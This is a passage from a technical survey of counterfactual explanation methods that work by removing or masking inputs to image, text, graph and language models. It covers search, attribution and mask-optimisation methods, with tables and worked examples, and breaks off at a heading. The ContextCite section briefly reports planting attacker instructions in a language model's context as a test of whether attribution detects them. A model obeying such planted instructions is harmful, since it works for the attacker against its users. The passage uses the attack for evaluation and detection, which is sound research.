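The largest gap was on a dataset of Facebook likes, where SEDC explained 70% of the neural network's predictions and LIME-C 94%. Ramon and colleagues found that when no single removal changes the score, SEDC has to choose at random and may reach its limit of 50 rounds before it finds a useful combination.

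Removing inputs at random can reveal ones that can substitute for each other. Suppose the score is 1 when at least one of two inputs is present and 0 when both are missing. Removing only one from the full input doesn't change the score, so SEDC has no basis for starting with either. But if we remove each input at random half of the time, the average score is 1 when the first input is present and 0.5 when it is missing. The same is true of the second input, so both rank above inputs that never affect the score.

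SEDC was usually the fastest, with a median time of less than a second on every dataset. It slowed down when changing a prediction took many removals, whereas LIME-C's time hardly depended on the number of removals. The median explanation was about the same size with all three methods. On a dating-site dataset, all three needed a median of about three removals to change the linear model's prediction, while removing inputs at random took 30.

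The comparison underestimates what SEDC can do, because Ramon and colleagues stopped it at the first explanation or after 50 rounds. LIME-C and SHAP-C can't backtrack, because they remove inputs in a fixed order. Ramon and colleagues suggest using a LIME or SHAP ranking to guide a search that continues after the first explanation.

On a dataset of Flickr comments, all three methods explained the same 28.7% of the neural network's predictions. The records had only about three active inputs each, and 50 rounds are enough to test every subset of a set of five inputs, so most of the unexplained predictions probably had no counterfactual set.

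*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) introduces FRED, which uses random removals to enumerate sets of words with fewer model runs. FRED makes about 3,000 copies of a text, replacing each word with a probability of one half, and runs the model once on each copy. To score a set of words, it compares the average confidence over all copies with the average over copies that lack the whole set. It tries sets of increasing size, up to ten words, until one lowers the average by at least 15%. Testing another set requires no new runs, but the estimates for large sets are rough because only about three of the 3,000 copies lack all the words in a given set of ten.

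FRED's results may also fail the removal test. If either of two words is enough for full confidence and no other word matters, the average confidence is 0.75, and it falls by a third, to 0.5, when the first word is missing. FRED would therefore return a single word, even though removing it from the original text changes nothing. We would still have to remove the word from the intact text to see whether the class changes.

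### Searching over parts of an image

We can use SEDC on an image by dividing the image into segments, such as areas of similar colour, and treating each segment like a word. An image with 50 segments needs 50 runs in the first round and 49 in the second, far fewer than a search over individual pixels would need.

The choice of removal value matters especially here, because the search always picks the removal that lowers the score most. If the network reacts to black patches themselves, as ResNet-50 does, a search that fills segments with black may choose segments because blacking them out disrupts the network, whether or not they show the object. Testing the final set with other fills takes only one run of the network per fill.

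### Removing sentences from a language model's context

People often give a language model documents along with a question, and may want to know which sentences led to its answer. This text is the model's context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, answer the question in much the same way as LIME:

1. Make 32 or more copies of the context, deleting each sentence with a probability of one half.
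2. For each copy, compute the probability p that the model would produce its original answer.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts log(p/(1 − p)) from which sentences are present, using a method called LASSO that sets most weights to zero.
4. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

A small number of copies is enough because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the context's 98 sentences accounted for most of the effect. The effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each separately, so a linear model fitted well.

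To evaluate ContextCite's scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability. A fall of 3 means the answer became about 20 times less likely. They used two language models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. Removing ContextCite's top sentences lowered the probability at least as much as removing those chosen by attention, gradients, similarity to the answer, or leave-one-out, which removes each sentence separately and ranks the sentences by the effect.

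They also tested the method on cases where the cause was known, by planting text in the context that made the model follow an attacker's instructions. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the method gave the planted text the highest score. This is strong evidence that the method works when a single passage determines the answer.

As with fidelity, a large fall doesn't show that the answer would change. To test that, we have to delete the sentences and have the model answer again. Deleting a sentence can also change what the others mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If we delete the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

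### When two sources state the same fact

If two sentences state the same fact, deleting one leaves the other, and the answer usually stays the same. Leave-one-out then gives both a score near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected that ContextCite's linear model might fail here too. Suppose n sentences each state the fact, and the language model gives the answer whenever at least one remains. A given sentence matters only if all the other n − 1 are missing, which happens in 1 of every 2ⁿ⁻¹ random copies. An ordinary linear model fitted to the probability itself gives each sentence a weight of 1 when n = 1, 0.5 when n = 2 and 0.125 when n = 4. LASSO may then set the smallest weights to zero.

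*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined a widely used set of questions about long documents such as company reports. About 20% of the questions involved a fact that also appeared somewhere other than the place marked as its source. For financial reports, the share was about half.

They then covered the marked source with a grey box or, for a text-only model, replaced it with a placeholder, and asked the question again. The table shows how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

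| Model | Fact appears once, source covered | Fact has copies, marked source covered | Fact has copies, all covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16% | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 20% | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 11% | 76% | 20% |

For 41% to 56% of the answers about repeated facts, covering the marked source did not change the answer, but covering every copy made it wrong. In these cases, the copies together are a counterfactual set. Each of the four models contributed only 25 to 32 such answers, so the percentages are rough, but the effect was large for all of them. Some answers stayed correct even with every known copy covered, because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

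When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the same documents with the text-only model, a marked source with copies scored about a third as much as one without. All the copies together scored about as much as a single unrepeated source, so the combined score still showed that the fact mattered, but the marked source ranked about 13th instead of third.

To fix this, they find the copies first and remove them together. A model writes down the fact the source provides, along with its key words and numbers. The method then looks for other passages that contain these or are about the same thing, and asks the model whether each passage establishes the fact by itself. For the three smaller models, covering every accepted passage reduced the share of answers that stayed correct from 76–86% to 32–38%. Covering every passage that contained a key word or number reduced it further, to 8–21%, but covered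 three times the area and disturbed more answers about unrepeated facts.

Removing every copy of a fact shows that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used. *One Fact, Many Places* points out this limit, which applies to every removal method. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) examines whether a method splits its score among repeated passages or gives it all to one of them. Giving it all to one makes the list clearer, but removing only that passage would still leave the answer unchanged.

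A model's memory can also act as a copy of a fact, so a model that learned the fact in training may give the same answer without the document. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends leave-one-out to distinguish reliance on the document from reliance on memory. It ignores passages whose removal doesn't make the answer less likely and converts the remaining effects into shares that add up to 1. With k passages, any passage with a share of at least 1/k counts as a source, and the method attributes the others to memory. However, the largest share is always at least 1/k, so the method identifies a source whenever any effect is above zero, even if every effect is tiny, as it would be with a repeated or memorised fact.

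*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well removing inputs reveals whether a model took a claim from the context or from memory. On its measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Across six models, leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and removing the whole context scored between 0.62 and 0.75. ContextCite, tested on one model with 64 random removals per claim, scored 0.51, no better than guessing. The paper's explanation is that after a removal, a model can still get the same value from the remaining sources or from memory, so its confidence falls little whether it originally used the context or memory.

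Before searching for sentences, it helps to ask the model the question once without any documents. If the model gives the same answer, there may be no set of sentences whose removal changes it.

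## Optimising a mask so that removal changes the prediction

A search removes whole inputs and runs the model again after each removal. With access to the network's gradients, we can estimate the effect of every input from a single run. But a gradient measures the effect of a small change, while removal is a yes-or-no choice. Optimisation methods therefore replace the choice with a *mask*, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each input, that says how much of each input to keep. Input i becomes

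mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)bᵢ,

where xᵢ is its original value and bᵢ its removal value. In a graph, an edge with a mask value of 0.3 passes messages at 30% of their normal strength.

The method runs the network on the masked input, computes a loss, and moves every mask value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this hundreds of times. To keep each mask value m between 0 and 1, many methods adjust an unrestricted number t and set m = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The number of inputs removed has no useful gradient, so most methods instead penalise the total amount removed, the sum of 1 − mᵢ. Rounding the final mask, usually at 0.5, gives the set of inputs to remove.

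### GNNExplainer and its convexity assumption

GNNExplainer applies this idea to graphs, but its loss measures something other than a change of class. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph G_S that shares as much information as possible with the prediction Y:

maximise MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S).

H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty of the GNN's prediction. It is 0 when one class has a probability of 1, and 1 bit when two classes have a probability of 0.5 each. H(Y) is constant because the GNN is fixed, so the best subgraph is the one that makes the prediction least uncertain.

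There are too many subgraphs to try them all. Ying and colleagues therefore make the subgraph random, keeping each edge with its own probability, and minimise the average entropy over all the subgraphs this could produce. They then replace that average with a single run on the average graph, in which each edge's weight is its probability of being there:

E[H(Y | G = G_S)] becomes H(Y | G = E[G_S]).

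The average graph is the soft mask. Ying and colleagues use its entropy in place of the average entropy over the individual graphs. To justify this, they assume that entropy is a convex function of the edge weights and apply Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function's value at an average is never more than the average of its values. They acknowledge that the assumption does not hold for neural networks, but report that minimising the entropy of the average graph, with some extra penalties, often gives good explanations anyway.

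The convexity assumption can fail with just one edge. Suppose a GNN is certain that a molecule is mutagenic when a bond is present, and certain that it isn't when the bond is absent. The entropy is zero in both cases, so the average is zero too. As the bond's weight falls gradually from 1 to 0, the probability of "mutagenic" falls from 1 to 0 and passes through 0.5, where the entropy is 1 bit. A convex function can't rise above zero between two points where it equals zero, so convexity fails for any edge whose removal changes a confident prediction.

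Convexity wouldn't fully justify the replacement either. Jensen's inequality would make the entropy of the average graph a lower bound on the average entropy, although the paper calls it an upper bound. The average entropy could therefore stay large even when the bound is small.

This assumption is separate from the non-convexity of class regions, which Bajaj and colleagues blame for failed removal tests. Repairing the assumption wouldn't make the explanations counterfactual, because the objective depends only on the GNN's output for the kept subgraph, not for the rest of the graph. In the maximum model, keeping either input leaves the prediction certain, so a single input is an ideal explanation by this measure, even though removing it doesn't change the prediction.

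Entropy doesn't depend on which class the GNN gives a high probability. To explain a particular class label, Ying and colleagues instead minimise −log P(c | masked graph), where c is the original class. They add a penalty for large masks and another for mask values far from both 0 and 1.

### Deleting part of an image

An image method from two years earlier did measure the effect of removal. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, minimise

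λ Σ(1 − mᵢ) + f_c(masked image),

where f_c is the network's confidence in the original class. The sum grows with the area deleted, and λ sets how far the confidence must fall to justify deleting one more pixel. "Deleting" here means replacing pixels with a constant colour, adding noise or blurring. They also describe the opposite problem, which is to minimise λ Σmᵢ − f_c(masked image). Its solution is a small region that preserves the confidence, and so a factual explanation.

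With this loss alone, the optimiser often finds patterns that confuse the network without removing the object. On a photograph of a cup, the mask drew swirls along the rim. On another photograph, it put sharp marks in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi reduce the problem by optimising a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells and enlarging it, penalising differences between neighbouring cells, and shifting the image by a few random pixels at each step:

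λ₁ Σ(1 − mᵢ) + λ₂ Σ|∇mᵢ|^β + the average of f_c over small shifts.

The middle term penalises differences between neighbours. One of the paper's examples shows why direct testing matters. Another explanation method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but blurring a box over the bumper raised the network's confidence in "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box chosen from the learned mask lowered that confidence considerably.

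*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) distinguishes the smallest region that is enough for a confident classification from the "smallest destroying region", whose removal prevents a confident classification. In a photograph of several seals, part of one seal's face with whiskers was enough for over 90% confidence. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover the evidence from the other seals too.

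They look for one region that does both jobs. Their mask M is 1 inside the explanation and 0 outside, and they minimise

λ₁TV(M) + λ₂AV(M) − log f_c(keep(M)) + λ₃ f_c(remove(M))^λ₄.

TV(M) measures how much neighbouring mask values differ, and AV(M) is the average mask value, which measures the region's size. The logarithm penalises low confidence when only the region remains, and the last term penalises high confidence when the region is removed. With the paper's settings of λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3, lowering the confidence after removal from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the loss by 0.63. Without the exponent, it would reduce the loss by only 0.045. The exponent therefore pushes the optimiser to keep removing evidence after the class has probably changed, so the region can be larger than the removal test requires.

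Dabkowski and Gal also avoid optimising a new mask for each image. They train a second network on 250,000 photographs to produce a mask in one pass, at more than 100 images a second. During training, they randomly switch between blurring the removed area and filling it with a noisy random colour, so that the second network can't adapt to one kind of fill.

### A loss that stays active until the class changes

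None of these image losses checks whether the predicted class has changed. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, built that check into the loss. Their method explains how a GNN classifies a node by deleting edges near it. If p is the confidence in the original class after the deletions, the loss is

[class unchanged] × log p + β × (number of edges removed).

The bracket equals 1 while the predicted class is unchanged and 0 once it changes. Until then, the optimiser lowers the loss by lowering p. Afterwards, only the size term remains, and it favours putting edges back.

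The lowest value of this loss doesn't identify a counterfactual set. With Lucic and colleagues' setting of β = 0.5, an untouched graph with p = 0.99 has a loss of −0.01, while a graph that changes class after one deletion has a loss of 0.5. The method finds counterfactual sets because, at each step, it rounds the mask, runs the GNN on the rounded graph, and stores the smallest set found so far that changes the class.

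They tested it on three artificial datasets in which the GNN must recognise nodes that belong to a known pattern: rings attached to a tree, grids attached to a tree, and house shapes attached to a denser random graph. For comparison, they generated 500 random masks per node and kept the smallest successful one. They also tried removing GNNExplainer's explanations, each set to the same number of edges as the pattern.

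| | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer: no set found | 21% | 7% | 39% |
| CF-GNNExplainer: edges removed | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| CF-GNNExplainer: sets entirely inside the pattern | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Random masks: no set found | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random masks: edges removed | 4.7 | 9.1 | 503 |
| GNNExplainer: class unchanged after removal | 55% | 35% | 82% |

When CF-GNNExplainer succeeds, its sets are small and in the right place. But the random masks succeeded for every node, so every node has a counterfactual set, and all of CF-GNNExplainer's failures here are failures of the optimisation. On BA-Shapes, even deleting all of the node's own edges, about 11 on average, failed for only 21% of nodes, compared with 39% for CF-GNNExplainer.

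### Keeping and removing together

A small counterfactual set may contain only part of the structure that the GNN's prediction depends on. Tan and colleagues give the example of a molecule that a GNN classifies as mutagenic because it contains nitrobenzene, a benzene ring with a nitro group attached. The factual mask covers the nitrobenzene but also includes edges from other carbon rings, since the subgraph is still sufficient for the prediction with them included. The counterfactual mask has only three edges, because deleting those is enough to break up the nitrobenzene. A mask that must pass both the factual and counterfactual tests covers exactly the nitrobenzene.

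Their method, CF², uses a mask M that is 1 for edges in the explanation. It can also use a second mask F for the nodes' features. Let s be the most likely class other than the original class c. The losses for keeping and removing the explanation are

L_f = max(0, γ + P(s | keep(M)) − P(c | keep(M)))

L_c = max(0, γ + P(c | remove(M)) − P(s | remove(M))),

and CF² minimises

ΣM + ΣF + λ(αL_f + (1 − α)L_c).

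The two sums measure size. λ sets the weight of the two tests relative to size, and α divides that weight between the keeping test and the removal test. The margin γ is 0.5. With two classes, L_f reaches zero when the confidence in c is at least 0.75 on the kept subgraph, and L_c reaches zero when that confidence is at most 0.25 after removal. Tan and colleagues set α to 0.6, which slightly favours the keeping test.

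The table compares the selected edges with the patterns known to determine the class. Precision is the percentage of selected edges that belong to the pattern, and recall is the percentage of the pattern's edges that the method selected. Mutag₀ is the set of molecules in which nitrobenzene determines the class.

| Method | Tree-Cycles: precision | Tree-Cycles: recall | Mutag₀: precision | Mutag₀: recall |
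|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 68% | 68% | 60% | 85% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 87% | 47% | 66% | 39% |
| CF² | 85% | 74% | 65% | 89% |

CF² finds far more of the pattern than CF-GNNExplainer, with similar precision. About a third of the edges it selects on Mutag₀ still lie outside the pattern, so its explanations are less tidy than the nitrobenzene drawing suggests. CF² does only slightly better in the removal test. Removing its explanations changed the predicted class for 77% of nodes on BA-Shapes and 71% on CiteSeer, a network of scientific papers, compared with 75% and 70% for CF-GNNExplainer. The larger gain is in sufficiency, at 68% on BA-Shapes against 41%.

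Achieving this with a joint mask means giving up irreducibility. If deleting three edges of the nitrobenzene changes the class, the whole group can't be an irreducible counterfactual set. A chemist who wants to know what the GNN recognised will probably prefer the whole group, while someone looking for the smallest change needs the three edges.

In *Learning Marked Temporal Point Process Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) apply both tests to models that predict the next event in a sequence, such as the next earthquake. They found that either test alone could select past events that predict what follows worse than the events left out. By default, they require the selected events to predict almost as well as the full history, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) at most 11% higher. The remaining events must predict much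 worse, with a perplexity at least 1.7 or 2 times that of the full history.

### When rounding undoes the change

A soft mask can change the predicted class without corresponding to any set of whole inputs. Suppose five edges each add 1 to a score, and the original class requires a score of at least 3. Removing whole edges changes the class only once three are gone. A soft mask can change it by lowering the score by slightly more than 2, and that reduction can be spread over the edges in many ways.

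| Mask values | Soft score | Edges removed after rounding | Final score | Class after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59, 0.59, 0.59, 0.59, 0.59 | 2.95 | none | 5 | unchanged |
| 0, 0, 0.9, 1, 1 | 2.9 | two | 3 | unchanged |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 1, 1 | 2.9 | three | 2 | changed |

All three masks change the class before rounding, but only the last one does so afterwards. The size penalty doesn't favour the last mask, since the total amount removed is 2.05 in the first row and 2.1 in the others. Gradient descent is likely to end at the mask in the first row, because the five edges have equal effects and their mask values stay equal if they start equal.

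This failure is easy to detect by running the model on the rounded input. The test is also worth running when the soft mask leaves the class unchanged, because rounding can change it. With mask values of 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 1 and 1, the soft score is 3.35 and the class is unchanged, but rounding removes three edges and changes the class.

GNNExplainer's penalty on intermediate values makes the mask less likely to fail after rounding. So does the margin in CF², because the soft mask must go well past the decision boundary. Neither guarantees that the rounded mask will change the prediction. A more direct remedy is to round at every step, as Liu and colleagues do with the "straight-through" trick. The model runs on the rounded values, but the gradient calculation treats rounding as if it had changed nothing. Every candidate mask therefore either keeps an input or removes it entirely. However,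 the gradient still describes a small change, and removal can move the input to another linear piece of the network, where that gradient no longer applies.

### Masks that don't move, or remove too much

Gradient descent can find substitute inputs that removing one input at a time would miss. In the maximum model, removing either input alone has no effect. Gradient descent lowers whichever input is larger, so the two values shrink together until both are low enough to change the class.

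The optimisation can also stop before it removes anything. Suppose a graph has ten edges, and the log-odds of the original class, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the number of edges kept minus five. The confidence p starts at 0.993, and removing six edges changes the class. As in Fong and Vedaldi's basic loss, we minimise the confidence plus λ for each edge removed. The table shows how many whole edges are removed when the loss is lowest.

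| λ | Edges removed at the lowest loss | Lowest loss | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.11 | changed |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.82 | changed |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.99 | unchanged |

No value of λ leads to the right answer, which is to remove six edges. Removing a seventh edge lowers the confidence by a further 0.15, so removing seven is better than removing six unless λ is above 0.15. But once λ is above about 0.12, removing none is better than removing six.

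Even with λ = 0.01, gradient descent from the full graph never reaches the lowest loss. At the start, reducing an edge's weight lowers the confidence at a rate of only 0.007 per edge, less than the penalty of 0.01, so the full graph is a local minimum. Its loss is 0.99, although removing all ten edges would reduce the loss to 0.11. Very confident predictions are especially prone to this problem because small changes barely affect them. Fong and Vedaldi start from a circular mask that already suppresses the original confidence by 99%, which helps avoid it. Running the optimisation from several starting masks is a practical way to check whether it returns the same set.

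Weights can also need retuning for each dataset. Tan and colleagues used values of λ from 20 to 1,000. The balance α mattered much less. On the two datasets where they varied it, every value they tried between 0 and 1 gave better explanations than using only one of the two tests.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes the need to balance size against effect. The method fixes the mask's area and finds the mask of that area that most affects the output. It repeats this for different areas to find the smallest one that reaches a chosen output. In the ten-edge example, we would look for the best set of one edge, then of two, and so on, stopping at six.

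A mask can also remove inputs unnecessarily. In the rule A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, the search by hand removed A₃ first. Gradient descent without a size penalty also shrinks A₃ fastest, because its gradient at the full input is 20, compared with 11 for A₁ and A₂. A₃ reaches zero when A₁ and A₂ are still at about 0.63, but the class changes only when those two fall below 0.5. Rounding then removes all three, so the final set needs the same pruning as one found by search.

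### When the optimiser finds no set

An empty result may mean that the optimiser failed or that no counterfactual set exists. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *ATEX-CF*, ran CF-GNNExplainer on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. CF-GNNExplainer found a counterfactual set for 54 of the 280 nodes that the GNN had classified correctly, and for 76 of the 220 that the GNN had misclassified. In the paper's main comparison on the same dataset, it changed the class for 49% of nodes, so its success rate depends heavily on the set-up, even within one paper.

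Some networks weaken the gradient before it reaches the mask. In a GNN that uses attention, each node divides a total weight of 1 among its neighbours. If a neighbour's share is a, the gradient for its edge contains the factor a(1 − a). With 100 similar neighbours, each share is 0.01 and the factor is about 0.01, so the mask values hardly change. Zhang and colleagues report unstable optimisation and give no scores for CF-GNNExplainer on the two attention-based networks they tested.

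Random masks can sometimes show that there is a set of inputs whose removal changes the prediction, as they did for CF-GNNExplainer's three artificial datasets. If random masks also fail to find one, it remains unknown whether such a set exists.

### Adding edges as well as removing them

Sometimes no deletion can change the prediction. Zhang and colleagues describe a lender's model that approves applicants with an income above 5 and more than three connections in a social network. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so the model rejects her. Deleting connections moves her further from approval, while adding one would get her approved.

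ATEX-CF gives each possible edit a number between −1 and 1. Values above 0.5 add an edge, values below −0.5 delete one, and values in between do nothing. Considering every missing edge would be too slow, so ATEX-CF takes its candidate additions from an adversarial attack, which tries to make a GNN misclassify a node. The loss combines the class-change term from CF-GNNExplainer with the number of edits and a penalty for unusual changes to the graph's structure. ATEX-CF rounds the values at every step, keeps at most five edits, and then drops any edit whose removal doesn't restore the original class.

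The table shows how often three of the methods, all tested on the same type of GNN, changed the predicted class within the five-edit limit. The last two columns give the average number of edits in ATEX-CF's successful explanations.

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² | ATEX-CF | ATEX-CF: edits | Of which additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 49% | 40% | 72% | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| ogbn-arxiv (citations) | 45% | 42% | 90% | 1.20 | 0.92 |
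| Chameleon (web pages) | 39% | 21% | 84% | 1.64 | 1.16 |
| Loan-Decision | 45% | 17% | 68% | 1.27 | 0.38 |
| BA-Shapes | 64% | 58% | 83% | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| Tree-Cycles | 49% | 46% | 58% | 1.29 | 0.69 |

ATEX-CF changed more predictions than the other two on every dataset, though a fourth method, C2Explainer, reached 74% on Tree-Cycles with larger edits. However, most of ATEX-CF's edits on five of the six datasets are additions. An added edge was never part of the input, so it shows what the graph lacked, not which of its edges supported the prediction. On BA-Shapes, an average of 1.21 of the 1.24 edits are additions, so the explanations show almost nothing about the original edges.

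In an experiment on Cora, Zhang and colleagues made each added edge exceed the whole edit budget, so ATEX-CF could only delete edges. Its success rate fell from 70% to 42%. Much of its advantage therefore comes from being allowed to add edges, which makes the problem easier. The structural penalty can't rule out every impossible edit. It limits changes in the number of edges and in how tightly neighbours are connected, but a new citation can pass both checks even if the cited paper appeared later than the one citing it.

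Zhang and colleagues' argument that the minimal set is unique has a gap. They assume that the GNN's response to edits is *submodular*, meaning that an edit's effect never grows as other edits accumulate, but this does not guarantee uniqueness. Suppose the score is A₁ + A₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a threshold of 2. Each removal always lowers the score by 1, so the assumption holds. But removing either input changes the class, so {A₁} and {A₂} are both irreducible counterfactual sets.

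When there are several minimal sets, the paper chooses one with a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, but an attack need not select the same one. This matters because the paper relies on uniqueness to argue that the edges an attack adds should resemble a counterfactual explanation. The experimental support for this resemblance is also indirect, since the paper compares the added edges with GNNExplainer's factual explanations of the attacked graph. The success rates in the table don't depend on this argument.

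*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) also adds edges, but does not optimise a mask for each graph. It first uses SubgraphX to find a factual explanation and deletes a few of its edges, which need not change the class. A second network, trained to predict missing edges, then proposes additions that would complete a pattern typical of another class. The framework tests many combinations and ranks the successful ones by their size and the fall in confidence.

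The next table gives the share of graphs for which each method changed the class, with the average number of edits in brackets. The random search tries small sets of additions and deletions first and stops at its first success or when time runs out. The framework's figures are for its simplest version.

| Dataset | CF² | Random search | Completion-aware framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs (artificial) | 79% (5.1) | 100% (1.0) | 87% (1.5) |
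| BA-4Motifs (artificial) | 61% (6.8) | 100% (1.2) | 71% (1.6) |
| BBBP (molecules) | 22% (2.1) | 65% (1.6) | 81% (3.0) |
| Twitter (sentiment) | 1% (1.6) | 44% (1.4) | 42% (4.5) |
| Graph-SST5 (sentiment) | 6% (2.2) | 54% (1.4) | 48% (3.6) |

The framework did much better than CF² on BBBP and the sentiment data, where CF² could only delete edges. But random search found smaller edits on every dataset and succeeded more often on all but BBBP. Random search wasn't clearly slower either. On Twitter it took about 59 seconds per graph, while the framework took about 7 seconds after running SubgraphX for 81 seconds.

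The framework's clearest advantage is that its edits usually target the pattern responsible for the original class. On BA-2Motifs, 90% of its edits touched this pattern, compared with 60% for random search and 59% for CF². Its sets of edits also contained almost no superfluous ones. On average, 99% of the smaller subsets of each set left the class unchanged, compared with 38% for CF², so most smaller subsets of CF²'s explanations would have been enough to change the class.

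## Learning explanations from decision regions shared by many inputs

Most mask methods run a separate optimisation for every graph. This is slow, and it means two nearly identical graphs can get quite different explanations. Bajaj and colleagues' RCExplainer instead trains one small network on many graphs, then uses it to choose the edges that explain any new graph.

The method has two aims. Removing the explanation should lower the GNN's confidence in the class it originally predicted as much as possible, and random noise in the graph's edges or node features should leave the explanation unchanged. Neither aim strictly requires the predicted class to change. To achieve both, the method bases its explanations on class boundaries shared by many similar graphs, since a boundary that fits hundreds of graphs is unlikely to depend on the noise in one of them.

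### Finding the shared boundaries

A GNN pools a whole graph into a list of numbers, called the graph's *embedding*, and its remaining layers turn the embedding into class scores. If these layers use ReLUs, they split the embedding space into pieces and are linear on each one, so the boundaries between classes are flat within each piece.

There can be far too many boundaries to list, so Bajaj and colleagues sample only 50 for each class. Each boundary comes from one training graph:

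1. Compute the graph's embedding α and the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores.
2. Compute w, the gradient of that gap with respect to the embedding.
3. Set b to the gap minus w·α. On this linear piece, the gap at any embedding x is then B(x) = w·x + b, and the two classes tie where B(x) = 0.

Suppose a graph has the embedding (3, 1), a gap of 2 and a gradient of (2, −1). Then b = 2 − 5 = −3, and the boundary is 2x₁ − x₂ − 3 = 0. The formula is exact only for the scores the network computes before converting them into probabilities, because that conversion isn't linear.

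The next step is to choose boundaries that together enclose many training graphs of one class c and few of any other. The method starts with no boundaries and repeatedly adds the one with the lowest ratio

(graphs of class c that it excludes + ε) / (other graphs that it excludes),

where ε is a small constant that helps to break ties. If one boundary would exclude 5 graphs of class c and 30 others, and another would exclude 1 and 10, the ratios are about 0.17 and 0.10, so the method adds the boundary that excludes fewer graphs overall. It stops when the enclosed region contains no more graphs of other classes than it would with all the sampled boundaries in place.

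The result is a *decision region*. The method sets aside the graphs of class c inside it and repeats the process on the rest until every training graph that the GNN assigns to class c belongs to a region.

### Training a network to choose edges

The network that chooses the edges has two layers. For each edge, it takes the GNN's final embeddings of the edge's two nodes and outputs a mask value M between 0 and 1. The explanation consists of the edges with M above 0.5. During training, the GNN runs on two soft versions of the graph. In "keep", each edge has weight M, and in "rest", it has weight 1 − M.

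Let Bᵢ(G), Bᵢ(keep) and Bᵢ(rest) be the values of boundary i's formula for the original graph and the two soft versions, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The main terms of the loss are

L_same = the average over all boundaries i of σ(−Bᵢ(G) × Bᵢ(keep))

L_opp = the minimum over all boundaries i of σ(Bᵢ(G) × Bᵢ(rest)).

The product of two B values is positive when both graphs are on the same side of the boundary. L_same uses every boundary of the region, because the kept part must be on the original side of all of them to stay inside. L_opp uses only the boundary that the rest of the graph is closest to crossing, or has crossed furthest, because crossing any one boundary is enough to leave the region.

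The full loss is λL_same + (1 − λ)L_opp, plus penalties for large masks and for mask values far from both 0 and 1. For whole graphs, Bajaj and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which gives removal nine times the weight of preservation. The table compares three possible explanations using the boundary from the example above, with B(G) = 2.

| Explanation | B(keep) | B(rest) | L_same | L_opp | 0.1 L_same + 0.9 L_opp |
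|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both tests | 1.5 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sufficient only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Counterfactual only | −0.5 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

An explanation whose removal changes the class, but which is not sufficient, has only a slightly higher loss than one that passes both tests. A sufficient explanation that fails the removal test has a loss about six times as high. On BA-2motifs, an artificial dataset, Bajaj and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.01 to 0.9. Removing the explanation lowered confidence most when λ was 0.1 and least when it was 0.9.

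Because L_opp uses a product, it also depends on how far the original graph was from the boundary. If B(G) is 0.1 instead of 2, a remainder at −1 gives a loss of 0.48, barely below the 0.5 it would give on the boundary. If B(G) is 10, the loss is still above 0.999 when the remainder is at 1, so the gradient is tiny until the remainder has almost reached the boundary. Very confident predictions cause the same problem for masks optimised one graph at a time, but here the network can still learn which edges matter from less extreme graphs.

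A network trained against a single boundary can also explain why the GNN chose one class rather than a particular alternative. Bajaj and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs from three classes, where each graph contains two patterns and each pair of classes shares one. For a graph of class 1, the network selected the pattern that class 2 lacks when trained against the boundary with class 2, and the other pattern when trained against the boundary with class 3.

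### What the experiments found

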